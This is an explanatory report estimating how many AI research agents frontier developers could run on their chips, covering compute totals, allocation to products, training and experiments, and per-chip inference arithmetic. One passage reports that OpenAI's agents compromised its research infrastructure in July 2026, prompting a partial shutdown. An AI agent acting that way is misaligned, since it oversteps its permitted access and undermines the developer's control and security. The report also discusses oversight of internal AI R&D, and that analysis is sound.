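# How many AI research agents a developer could run on its compute

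## The question and the quantities it needs

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, now use those models to do part of their own research. The models work as agents, which are sessions of a language model that write code, run it, read the results and continue, while a person checks in from time to time. A developer can start another agent whenever it has free chips, so the size of this workforce depends more on hardware than on hiring. Outsiders have fair estimates of how many chips the largest developers use, but very little information about how much research the developers do with them. One way to narrow this gap is to calculate the largest number of agents that could run on the chips at once, and then the number of human researchers who could do the same amount of work.

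Published figures for such a workforce differ widely. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. In September 2026 Anthropic published a count of its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Epoch AI's central estimate is more than 200 times Anthropic's count, and the bottom of its interval is about 13 times that count.

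Both numbers can be right because they measure different things at different companies, almost a year apart. Epoch AI's figure is an amount of human work, and it covers all the chips OpenAI used to run models, including those serving ChatGPT users. Anthropic's figure is the number of research and engineering sessions in progress, and it doesn't account for how much each session gets done. To compare them, we need the quantities that convert one measure into the other.

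### Why outsiders calculate at all

The question matters because a developer could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed about how likely a dramatic speed-up of AI research was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that it might happen inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems were used outside it. Researchers would then understand less about how the next model was made, because agents had done more of the work, and everyone else would have less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. Watching for new products would reveal the speed-up late, since companies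 often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

Public evidence on all this comes almost entirely from what companies choose to publish, as Toner and colleagues point out, and the companies do not dispute it. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks show a good deal about what models can do, but that evidence from inside the companies is needed to tell how much the models speed up AI development. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, made a similar point in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that outside observers struggle to gauge the pace of research because most of it happens within the laboratories.

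Giving an outside examiner access solves only part of the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic provided. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, the public can read METR's conclusions but lacks most of what it would need to check them.

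A calculation from outside starts with hardware because chips are harder to hide than research results. A developer has to buy or rent chips, house them and supply them with power, and each step involves other companies, some of which publish accounts. How much a given number of agents would speed up research is a separate question, on which the workshop's participants also disagreed.

### What an agent does with a chip

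The word "agent" has no settled meaning, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such systems, does not choose among the existing definitions. For counting, it is enough to define a concurrent agent as one session of a model that is working on a task at a given moment.

Suppose the task is to find out why a program crashes. The model reads the instructions and the program's code, then generates text that ends in a command, perhaps to rerun the program with more detailed logging. Ordinary software carries out the command, and the model generates nothing while the program runs. The software then adds the log to the session's text, and the model generates its next step from all the text so far. This cycle repeats, often many times, until the agent finishes or gets stuck.

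Anthropic's numbers give a rough rate for the cycle. Mint reports that the company's monitoring system analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If the 30,000 agents made all of them, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. The rate per agent was lower if agents elsewhere in the company made some of the decisions.

The chip's part of this work is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 182,000 words, which Epoch AI counts as around 240,000 tokens.

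Each new token depends on all the tokens before it in the session. To avoid reprocessing them every time, the chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds. It has to sit in the chip's fast memory while the model generates text, and it grows as the session gets longer.

While an agent waits for a tool, the chip can compute for other agents, so one chip can serve several at once. But the waiting agent's cache takes up memory that the others could use. The operator can move the cache to slower storage and fetch it back later, or delete it and recompute it, but either choice uses extra resources. Either computing speed or memory can therefore limit how many agents a chip serves, depending on how long the sessions are and how much of their time the agents spend waiting.

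An agent's running time includes short waits for tools but not waits for a person, which can be long. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce there. Business Today's article on the study, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. That is a press paraphrase, and the 80% may be a share of the delays rather than of whole sessions. If it is a share of whole sessions, five open sessions would amount to one working agent.

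### What else the chips do, and how to add them up

Research agents compete for chips with the rest of the company's work. Training produces a new model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, over vast amounts of text and practice problems. Experiments are smaller runs that test research ideas, such as a change to the training method, before the developer commits to a full training run. Inference serves both paying customers and research agents.

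An AI research agent uses a developer's chips in two ways. It uses inference compute to read and write, and testing its proposals takes experiment compute, for example to train a small model to find out whether a new training method works. A developer that gave every spare chip to agents would have none left to test their proposals.

Developers use chips of several makes and generations, and analysts convert them to one unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip's H100e is its peak computing speed divided by that of the H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Ten chips that each reach 2.5 times the H100's peak speed count as 25 H100e. The unit leaves out memory, so two sets of chips with the same H100e can hold different numbers of KV caches. Epoch AI notes that in long sessions, a chip's memory-reading speed, rather than its computing speed, typically limits how fast it generates text.

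No real workload reaches a chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves, and Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% for inference. At 10%, a developer needs ten H100e to do the computation that one H100e would do at peak speed.

### The calculation as one chain

The whole calculation is a product of four quantities:

concurrent agents = compute in use × share free for research agents × agents served per unit of compute

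equivalent researchers = concurrent agents × researcher-equivalents per agent

Compute in use means the chips a developer can run at a given date, whether it owns or rents them. The share free for research agents is what remains after products, training and experiments. The number of agents served per unit of compute depends on model size, session length, waits, utilisation and memory. The last quantity converts agents into researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of agent work that matches a human researcher's working day, on tasks the agent can do.

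Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that a developer has 1,000,000 H100e and leaves 10% of them, or 100,000, to research agents. If each H100e serves two agents, 200,000 agents can run at once. Suppose also that an agent-workday, meaning eight hours of agent running time, gets half as much done as a researcher does in a day. An agent running around the clock completes three agent-workdays per day, which equals the work of 1.5 researchers, so the 200,000 agents are equivalent to 300,000 researchers. It is easy to omit the factor of three, or count it twice, when one estimate counts agents running at once and another counts work per day.

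The phrase "on tasks that the agent can do" greatly affects what a count of equivalent researchers means. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into the tasks of research engineers, such as implementing an experiment or fixing bugs, and those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas should get compute. They wrote that AI systems appeared to be most useful for engineering tasks, especially coding. A developer with 300,000 equivalent researchers could therefore have an enormous supply of coding labour but very little additional judgement about what to code.

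The answer is the product of four quantities, so their errors multiply too. Suppose each quantity could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If all four err in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 16. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The usual rule is to add the squares of the errors on a logarithmic scale and take the square root, which gives a factor of four.

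### What an outsider can measure

| Quantity | Unit | What an outsider has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in use | H100e | Press reports, chip purchases, data centres; an estimate with a moderate error |
| Share free for research agents | per cent | Occasional disclosures by the company; otherwise an assumption |
| Agents served per unit of compute | agents per H100e | A calculation from known chips and a guessed model |
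| Researcher-equivalents per agent | researchers per agent | Tests on selected tasks; otherwise an assumption |

Compute in use is the quantity outsiders know best. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total at around 1.1 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 800,000 to 1.4 million. The top of that interval is less than twice the bottom, while the top of the interval for digital workers is 750 times the bottom, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the steps after the chip count. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists two May 2026 studies, one on how much of the world's AI compute the frontier laboratories use and one on global inference capacity.

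The developer knows what share of its compute goes to research agents, or could work it out from its records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with the portion of research done by AI and the oversight of agents. Few such disclosures exist, and none of them requires competitors to publish the same information.

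The number of agents a unit of compute can run depends on the specifications of the chips, which are public, and of the models, which are not. Epoch AI had to guess that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, and the estimate of computation per token has the same sixfold range. How much researcher time an agent is worth is more uncertain, because even the developer, with full access to its own logs, has no agreed way to measure it.

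### Ceilings, best estimates and observed counts

Discussions of this subject use ceilings, best estimates and observed counts, and people often quote one as if it were another. For a Friday concert, the hall's 2,000 seats are a ceiling, the manager's expected audience of 1,200 is a best estimate, and the 1,150 tickets sold by Thursday are an observed count. Quoting the number of seats as the expected audience would overstate it by 800 people.

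A ceiling is the number of agents that could run under stated assumptions about the model, the sessions and the share of compute. A smaller model or shorter sessions would raise it without any new chips. A best estimate is meant to give the number of agents a developer actually runs, so it has to allow for idle capacity, agents that wait on people, and the possibility that the company has no use for more of them. An observed count comes from the developer's own systems.

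Epoch AI's 7 million is the median of a range, but it is still an estimate of what the hardware could support, and the range reflects uncertainty about that capacity. A calculation that uses a middling value at every step gives a middling estimate of capacity, and the real capacity may well be higher. A safe upper bound, which the true number cannot exceed, needs a generous value at every step. With four steps, each uncertain by a factor of two, that bound is 16 times the central estimate.

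If a developer reports more agents than the ceiling allows, either some assumption is wrong or the two figures define an agent differently. A count far below the ceiling doesn't test it, because the ceiling may be correct and the developer well short of it, or the ceiling may be much too high. The reported count can also be unclear. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports Anthropic's figure as over 30,000 agents at the company, while Mint reports it as about 30,000 on the company's most-used internal platform. If Mint's wording is the exact one, 30,000 is a minimum for the whole company, because it leaves out agents on other platforms.

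## How much compute is left after products, training and experiments

Most of a frontier developer's chips are already used for products, training and experiments. Estimating how much compute is left for research agents means subtracting these uses from the developer's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated the compute in use at five American developers at the end of 2025.

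| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI estimates each row by simulation. It draws a plausible value for every uncertain input, computes the total and repeats this many times (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The median is the middle result, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Some chips may be idle at times, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how busy they are.

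H100e measures peak computing speed and leaves out memory, which matters for agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold. A million H100e of recent chips can therefore support more agents than a million H100e of older ones.

### From gigawatts to chips

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmer ones because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the full method for converting those figures to H100e.

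The first problem is that the 1.9 GW could mean either IT power, which is the electricity used by servers and networks, or the whole building's consumption, which also includes cooling and other systems. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power. If OpenAI meant the whole building's consumption, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100e. After also allowing for rounding and errors in OpenAI's number, Epoch AI estimates a median IT power of 1,950 megawatts (MW), with an interval from 1,441 to 2,291.

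How much compute that power supports depends heavily on which chips use it. OpenAI doesn't publish a list, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow for installation. An H100, with its share of the server and network equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt therefore runs about 690 H100e of the older chip or about 1,210 H100e of the newer one. At 1,950 MW, a fleet made up only of H100s would come to 1.34 million H100e, and a fleet of GB200s to 2.36 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.74 million.

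Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's spending. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at the end of 2025, divided it by the rental price of a chip, and got 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. The 2025 agreement is still useful, because an error in watts per chip wouldn't also affect rental prices. But it doesn't rule out a mistake in what OpenAI reports about itself, and OpenAI has reasons to appear to have a lot of compute. Exame's *OpenAI diz a investidores que superou Anthropic em poder computacional* (2026) describes a memo in which the company cited its 1.9 GW to persuade investors that it was ahead of Anthropic.

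Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic rests on the same memo, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Because that figure came from a rival, Epoch AI widened the uncertainty. It also applied a lower conversion rate, about 865 H100e per megawatt, because it thinks roughly half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that computes less per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which seems low for a company with three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain some of the gap. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, alone held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which is independent evidence that the total isn't wildly wrong.

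### Which of these chips a developer can direct

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so a count of owned chips would show almost none for them. Epoch AI therefore counts chips by user. Counting owned chips would also overstate what the AI laboratories at Google and Meta have, because the two companies own far more chips than those laboratories can use.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025. Some of those chips were in transit, in storage or waiting for installation, so Epoch AI counts 69% of them, or 3.42 million, as running. Google has said that about half its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of the cloud half runs DeepMind's models for business customers, and that 57% of the other half goes to DeepMind's research and consumer products. Together, these guesses give DeepMind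 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. Both guesses have wide ranges, and DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

The same steps reduce Meta's compute from 2.31 million H100e owned to 1.72 million running. About half of these go to Meta Superintelligence Labs and the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI then adds about 90,000 H100e of rented chips.

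Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's 1.9 GW probably leaves those servers out. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) estimates that including them would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and 50% at most. A ceiling on research agents should exclude them, because OpenAI can't reassign them. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips that run its models on partners' clouds, and the estimate of 1.19 million H100e probably includes them. Epoch AI now puts them at about 10% of Anthropic's compute. If Anthropic has no control over them, roughly 120,000 H100e of its total aren't available for research.

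### How much the totals have grown in 2026

The end-of-2025 figures are already out of date, but Epoch AI has not made a formal estimate for 2026. The available plans and spending figures all point to rapid growth.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in testimony that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's compute will more than triple, since newer chips give more computing power per dollar. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. If OpenAI's compute quadruples over 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, it would have passed 4 million H100e by mid-August. This extrapolation is consistent with the budget, since $50 billion rents an average of 2.9 to 3.8 million H100e over the year at $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour.

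Anthropic's spending has grown faster still. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, and part of a second one, for $1.25 billion a month. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You put Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. At the same rental prices, that would pay for 2.3 to 3.0 million H100e, 2 to 2.5 times the December 2025 figure. The lower end is more likely, because the sum covers more than chip rental and SpaceX seems to have charged a high price.

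### What product serving takes

OpenAI uses its chips to serve around a billion people and to do research and development (R&D), which includes training new models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. About $8 billion of the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2025 went to R&D. Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers in October 2025 assumed that serving products used a slightly smaller share of compute, about 44%. The difference is small next to the other uncertainties, and on either figure OpenAI had around 900,000 H100e for R&D at the end of 2025.

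This number is less reliable than the total because it applies an even split for the whole of 2025, when OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled, to the figure of 900,000 for the last day of the year. If OpenAI used most of its new chips to serve customers in the autumn, the R&D share in December was below half. No public information shows whether it did.

For the other developers the split is even less certain. Epoch AI says that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, which would leave Anthropic at least 600,000 H100e for R&D. It estimates DeepMind's R&D compute to be on the order of 1 million H100e, but the evidence is weak because Alphabet's accounts list shared AI research within a larger item of about $17 billion.

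### Training runs, generated data and experiments

After products, the next use of compute is training new models, and the run that produces a flagship model can occupy a very large number of chips at once. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days. If those were GB200s, the run used about 250,000 H100e, more than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025.

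But a run like that lasts only 90 to 120 days, so its 250,000 H100e average between 60,000 and 85,000 over a year. Infobae estimates that running the chips costs $500 million to $1 billion, which is 1% to 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The estimate is rough, and it may not cover all the stages of training after the main run. Even if the true cost were five times the estimate, the final run would take no more than a tenth of the budget.

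Epoch AI similarly found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 R&D compute for research and experiments, and less for final training runs. It sees the same pattern at other laboratories. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models there, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000.

An idea for a better training method has to work in a small model before anyone tries it in a larger one, and many ideas fail at each size. Researchers also have to find good settings for the final run, and they sometimes train a large model that the company never releases. The compute for all of this work counts as R&D compute, and a developer needs it whether people or agents propose the ideas.

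Compute used to generate training data is harder to classify because the chips run inference, as they do for a customer or a research agent. A developer has an existing model write solutions or other text, discards most of the output as poor, and trains a new model on the rest. An outsider who could see a developer running thousands of internal model sessions couldn't tell whether they were doing research or generating training data.

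### A forecast with a row for research agents

None of these accounts shows how much compute the agents use. The best-known attempt to estimate their share is in a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), divides up the compute of a leading AI company, using OpenAI as the model for the early years of the forecast.

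| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research automation (agents) | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring of AI output | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
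| Total compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

The 6% is a guess rather than a finding, since Dean labelled this part of the work "a best guess not an informed forecast". He was more confident in his sections on how many chips the world would make and who would use them, which he labelled "uncertain but informed".

He based the agents' row on how people used AI in 2024. He estimated that 1,000 H100s would have been enough for 1,000 employees to use about 800,000 tokens a day each, and he expected use to rise as models improved. The agents' share of compute stops rising at 6% because, in his scenario, agents make research labour abundant in 2027, and a company that gave agents more compute would have too little left to test what they propose. Experiments therefore grow from 14% to 35% of compute during 2027 while the agents' share stays the same. The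 agents' compute still grows from about 400,000 H100e in early 2027, enough by his estimate for some 300,000 copies of a model, to about 1 million at the end of the year.

Dean's total in the table for 2025, an average of 1 million H100e, was a good forecast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100e over the year, which averages about 900,000 if the growth rate was constant. Dean's split was less accurate, since it gave customers 30% in 2025 and OpenAI spent about half its compute on them.

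Dean's rows for training and experiments also seem to conflict with Epoch AI's account of 2024, since they give training runs ten times as much compute as experiments. Differing definitions probably explain part of the conflict. Dean's training row includes attempts at a next-generation model as well as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at tasks, and Epoch AI could count much of that work as research. The two accounts agree better on total R&D. Dean's four R&D rows add up to 65% for 2024, which fits Epoch AI's statement that OpenAI gave R&D more than half of its compute that year.

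### Why subtraction alone can't give the agents' share

In 2025 products took about half of OpenAI's compute and R&D took the other half, so subtracting both leaves nothing. Chips for research agents have to come from one of those halves, and the R&D half probably already includes the chips that agents use. The developer therefore decides how much compute agents get by choosing what to give up. It can move chips from experiments to agents if it expects more progress that way, or from products to agents if it will accept less revenue, and it can reverse either decision later.

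OpenAI has published unusual evidence of how quickly such moves can happen. In July 2026 the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down part of its training system. On 7 August it restricted Astra further, after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2% in the following week compared with the week before, while the chips allocated to other classes rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

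OpenAI didn't give the relative sizes of these classes, but they can be worked out from the percentages. If a 17.2% rise in the other classes equalled 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra's, the other classes must have started with about three times as many chips as Astra. Astra therefore had about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only 2% to 3%. Within about a week, researchers had found other uses for most of the chips that the new rules took away from Astra, their most advanced model.

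The evidence is limited to the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, and the chips went from one kind of model training to another. Moving chips from customers to research would be a bigger step, and OpenAI published nothing on that. The company was also using the data to argue that restrictions on one model redirect compute without freeing it. Still, the episode is evidence against treating each use of compute as a fixed requirement. When OpenAI couldn't use chips for Astra, it moved them to the next most useful work, which could just as well be running research agents.

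Physical constraints limit this flexibility, but they restrict large training runs more than agents. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, usually on a single site. One agent needs only enough chips to hold the model and its own KV cache, so agents can use clusters that are too small or too far apart for a large run.

### What it costs to take chips from customers

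A developer that wanted many more agents could serve fewer customers instead of cutting its experiments, but in 2026 that has become expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips can produce with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold. If both trends held for a year, demand would nearly triple relative to supply.

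These numbers are uncertain, and Epoch AI treats them with caution. The demand trend comes from counts of tokens at Google and across the industry, which don't separate large models from small ones. A tenfold rise in tokens from small models would need far less than ten times the chips. Prices changed over the same period, and developers are learning to serve the same quality of output with less compute. The supply trend may be too low for agent work, given the 4.6-fold growth that Li found, but demand was still growing about twice as fast as Li's figure.

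Epoch AI estimated that demand at current prices is between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. It calculated that Nvidia's newest chips, which provide about 40% of the world's computing power, could produce 20 billion tokens per second for short requests to a large open model, but only 500 million when each request has 128,000 tokens of input. Coding agents tend to send long requests, so research agents would compete with paying customers for the capacity that is likely to be scarcest.

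There are other signs that compute is scarce. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic lowered its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered them incentives to work at other times. OpenAI told investors that computing capacity had become a limit on its products, according to Exame. A single company can rent more chips, but the industry as a whole is limited by the total supply. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

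At a rental price of $2 an hour, 100,000 H100e cost about $1.8 billion a year. A developer that gives them to research agents also loses whatever customers would have paid above that cost, which could be more than the rent. How soon it loses revenue depends on the customer. A business that pays by the token stops paying at once, while a subscriber on a flat monthly price pays the same after a cut in quota, so the developer loses that revenue later, if the subscriber leaves.

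If customers use fewer tokens at night, a developer can also run agents on the chips it rented for the afternoon peak, at almost no extra cost. Anthropic's incentives for off-peak use suggest that its demand varies this way. Long research tasks can wait for those hours more easily than customers' questions can.

The shortage doesn't determine how many chips agents will get, because it raises the value of research as well as the price of chips. A company that expects better models to bring in far more revenue next year may turn some customers away now. In Dean's scenario, this happens in 2027 and the customers' share of compute falls to 13%. In 2025, the shift was in the opposite direction, toward customers.

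### Three allocations

No developer has published what share of its compute it allocates to agents, so the table applies three different shares to Epoch AI's medians for OpenAI and Anthropic. These are the two companies that have published the most about their agents.

| Allocation to research agents | Share of compute in use | OpenAI, end of 2025 (H100e) | Anthropic, end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
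| Small internal share | 5% | 87,000 | 60,000 |
| All R&D compute | 50% | 870,000 | 595,000 |
| Whole fleet | 100% | 1,740,000 | 1,190,000 |

The small internal share, 5%, is the case closest to normal operation. It lies between Dean's figures for 2026 and 2027 and is as much a guess as they are. A developer could sustain it for years because it leaves products, training and experiments nearly untouched. The real share could be two or three times as large without anyone outside noticing, because the extra chips would come from the R&D half, which no developer reports in detail.

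Giving agents all the R&D compute would stop all training runs and experiments. The agents could still write code, read papers and analyse old results, but they couldn't train a model to test a new idea. A developer might do this for a few days, for example during a pause in training, but it would make little sense for a year. The 50% figure comes from OpenAI's accounts and is probably too low for Anthropic, which spent more than half its compute on research and training in 2025.

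Running agents on the whole fleet would also take ChatGPT and Claude offline. No company would choose that, and Anthropic may not have the right to redirect some of the chips it uses. This case sets an upper limit, because a developer can't give agents more chips than it has.

The highest case is 20 times the lowest, so better chip counts would do little to narrow the range. Adjusting for the date matters more. To compare these cases with agent counts from August 2026, multiply both columns by about 2 to 2.5, which puts the small internal share at roughly 170,000 to 220,000 H100e for OpenAI and 120,000 to 150,000 for Anthropic.

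## How many agents a given amount of compute can serve at once

Analysts have used four methods to estimate how many agents can run on the chips a developer sets aside for them. They have divided the chips' computing speed by the work each token takes, reasoned from the model's training run, calculated how many sessions fit in the chips' memory, and replayed recorded agent sessions on real machines. Converted to agents per H100e, the estimates range from less than 1 to about 80. Much of this range comes from different assumptions about the model, session length and the speed of each agent.

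### Computing speed divided by the work per token

The simplest estimate needs only one line of arithmetic:

tokens per second = chips × peak speed × utilisation ÷ operations per token

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one to multiply a number by the parameter and one to add the product to a running total. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are a small fraction of all its parameters.

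If GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, as Epoch AI guesses, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Epoch AI based its calculation on the 480,000 H100e it thought OpenAI was using for inference in 2025. At peak speed, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but usually good enough for running a model. With 8-bit numbers, 480,000 H100e would do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day at full speed, or 4 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ at 5% to 30% utilisation. Epoch AI used a round 10²⁵ and got roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

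It then made a second estimate from the number of people using ChatGPT. It projected that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025, assumed 4,000 tokens per message, and added a quarter for customers who use the models through their own software. That comes to 20 trillion tokens a day, and combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed a similar number, around 35 trillion a day in July 2025, although that count may include the text the models read. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, since the 4,000 tokens per message is an assumption too.

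A total of 19 trillion tokens a day across 480,000 H100e is about 460 tokens a second per H100e. If each agent needs 30 tokens a second, one H100e can serve 15 agents, or 8 to 80 across the full range of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

This estimate is probably too high, because it counts only the tokens that the model writes, and agents read far more than they write. In a collection of coding sessions that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in August 2026, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 tokens of output. The server already had about 96% of the input in its KV cache, but it still had to process the remaining 5,700 or so tokens, about 13 times as many as it wrote.

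Epoch AI also left out how fast each session runs, and acknowledged that a better calculation would model the chips' memory directly. Assuming a low utilisation can account for memory limits on average, but not for how the number of agents changes when their sessions get longer.

### What the training run implies

Another estimate doesn't require knowing the model's size or the number of chips. Training a model on a token takes the same two operations per parameter as generating one, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a rule of thumb that Dean also uses.

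Suppose a cluster trained a model with P parameters on D tokens in T seconds. It did 6 × P × D operations in that time, so its speed was 6PD/T operations a second. Generating one token takes 2P operations. Dividing the first by the second gives the rate at which the same cluster can generate tokens:

tokens per second = 6PD/T ÷ 2P = 3D/T

The parameter count P cancels out, so a cluster that trained on a body of text in four months could write three times as much text in the next four months. Holden Karnofsky used this reasoning in 2022 to argue that a company with a human-level system could run a very large number of copies of it, and Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024.

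For example, Dean thought OpenAI's 2024 spending was consistent with one large training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, on 100,000 H100s for four months, and he guessed that the company's largest model was equivalent to one with 2 trillion active parameters. If the run produced that model, it used 25 trillion tokens, since 3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹²) = 2.5 × 10¹³. Four months is about 10.5 million seconds, so the cluster could generate 3 × 25 trillion ÷ 10.5 million, or about 7 million tokens a second. At 30 tokens a second each, that is enough for about 240,000 agents, or 2.4 per H100.

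The model's size drops out of the formula, but it still matters here because nobody outside OpenAI knows D, the number of tokens the model trained on. With the same number of training operations, a model half the size would have trained on twice as many tokens, and the cluster could serve twice as many agents. The formula is most useful when a developer has disclosed D.

The estimate also assumes that the chips work as efficiently when they generate text as when they train. The training run in the example achieved about 29% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed. If inference reaches only 10% of the 8-bit peak, which is plausible, the cluster generates about 5 million tokens a second instead of 7 million. Like Epoch AI's estimate, this one ignores the input that agents have to read.

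Newer training methods make D harder to define. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of the text that it then trains on. If the cluster generated every training token, each one took eight operations per parameter, and the formula becomes 4D/T. If the cluster generated 16 tokens for each one it kept, the ratio Dean assumed for one kind of synthetic data, the formula becomes 19D/T. Dean expected ordinary training on existing text to fall from 60% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024 to 10% in early 2027, so the simple formula applies to a shrinking share of training compute.

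### Many slow agents or a few fast ones

A third estimate starts from the chips' fast memory, which limits both how many KV caches fit beside the model and how quickly the chips can read them. Serving many sessions together saves work, because the chips read the model's parameters once for the whole group. They still have to read each session's cache separately. Two formulas follow:

most sessions = (memory − model) ÷ cache per session

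tokens per second for each session = memory speed ÷ (model + sessions × cache per session)

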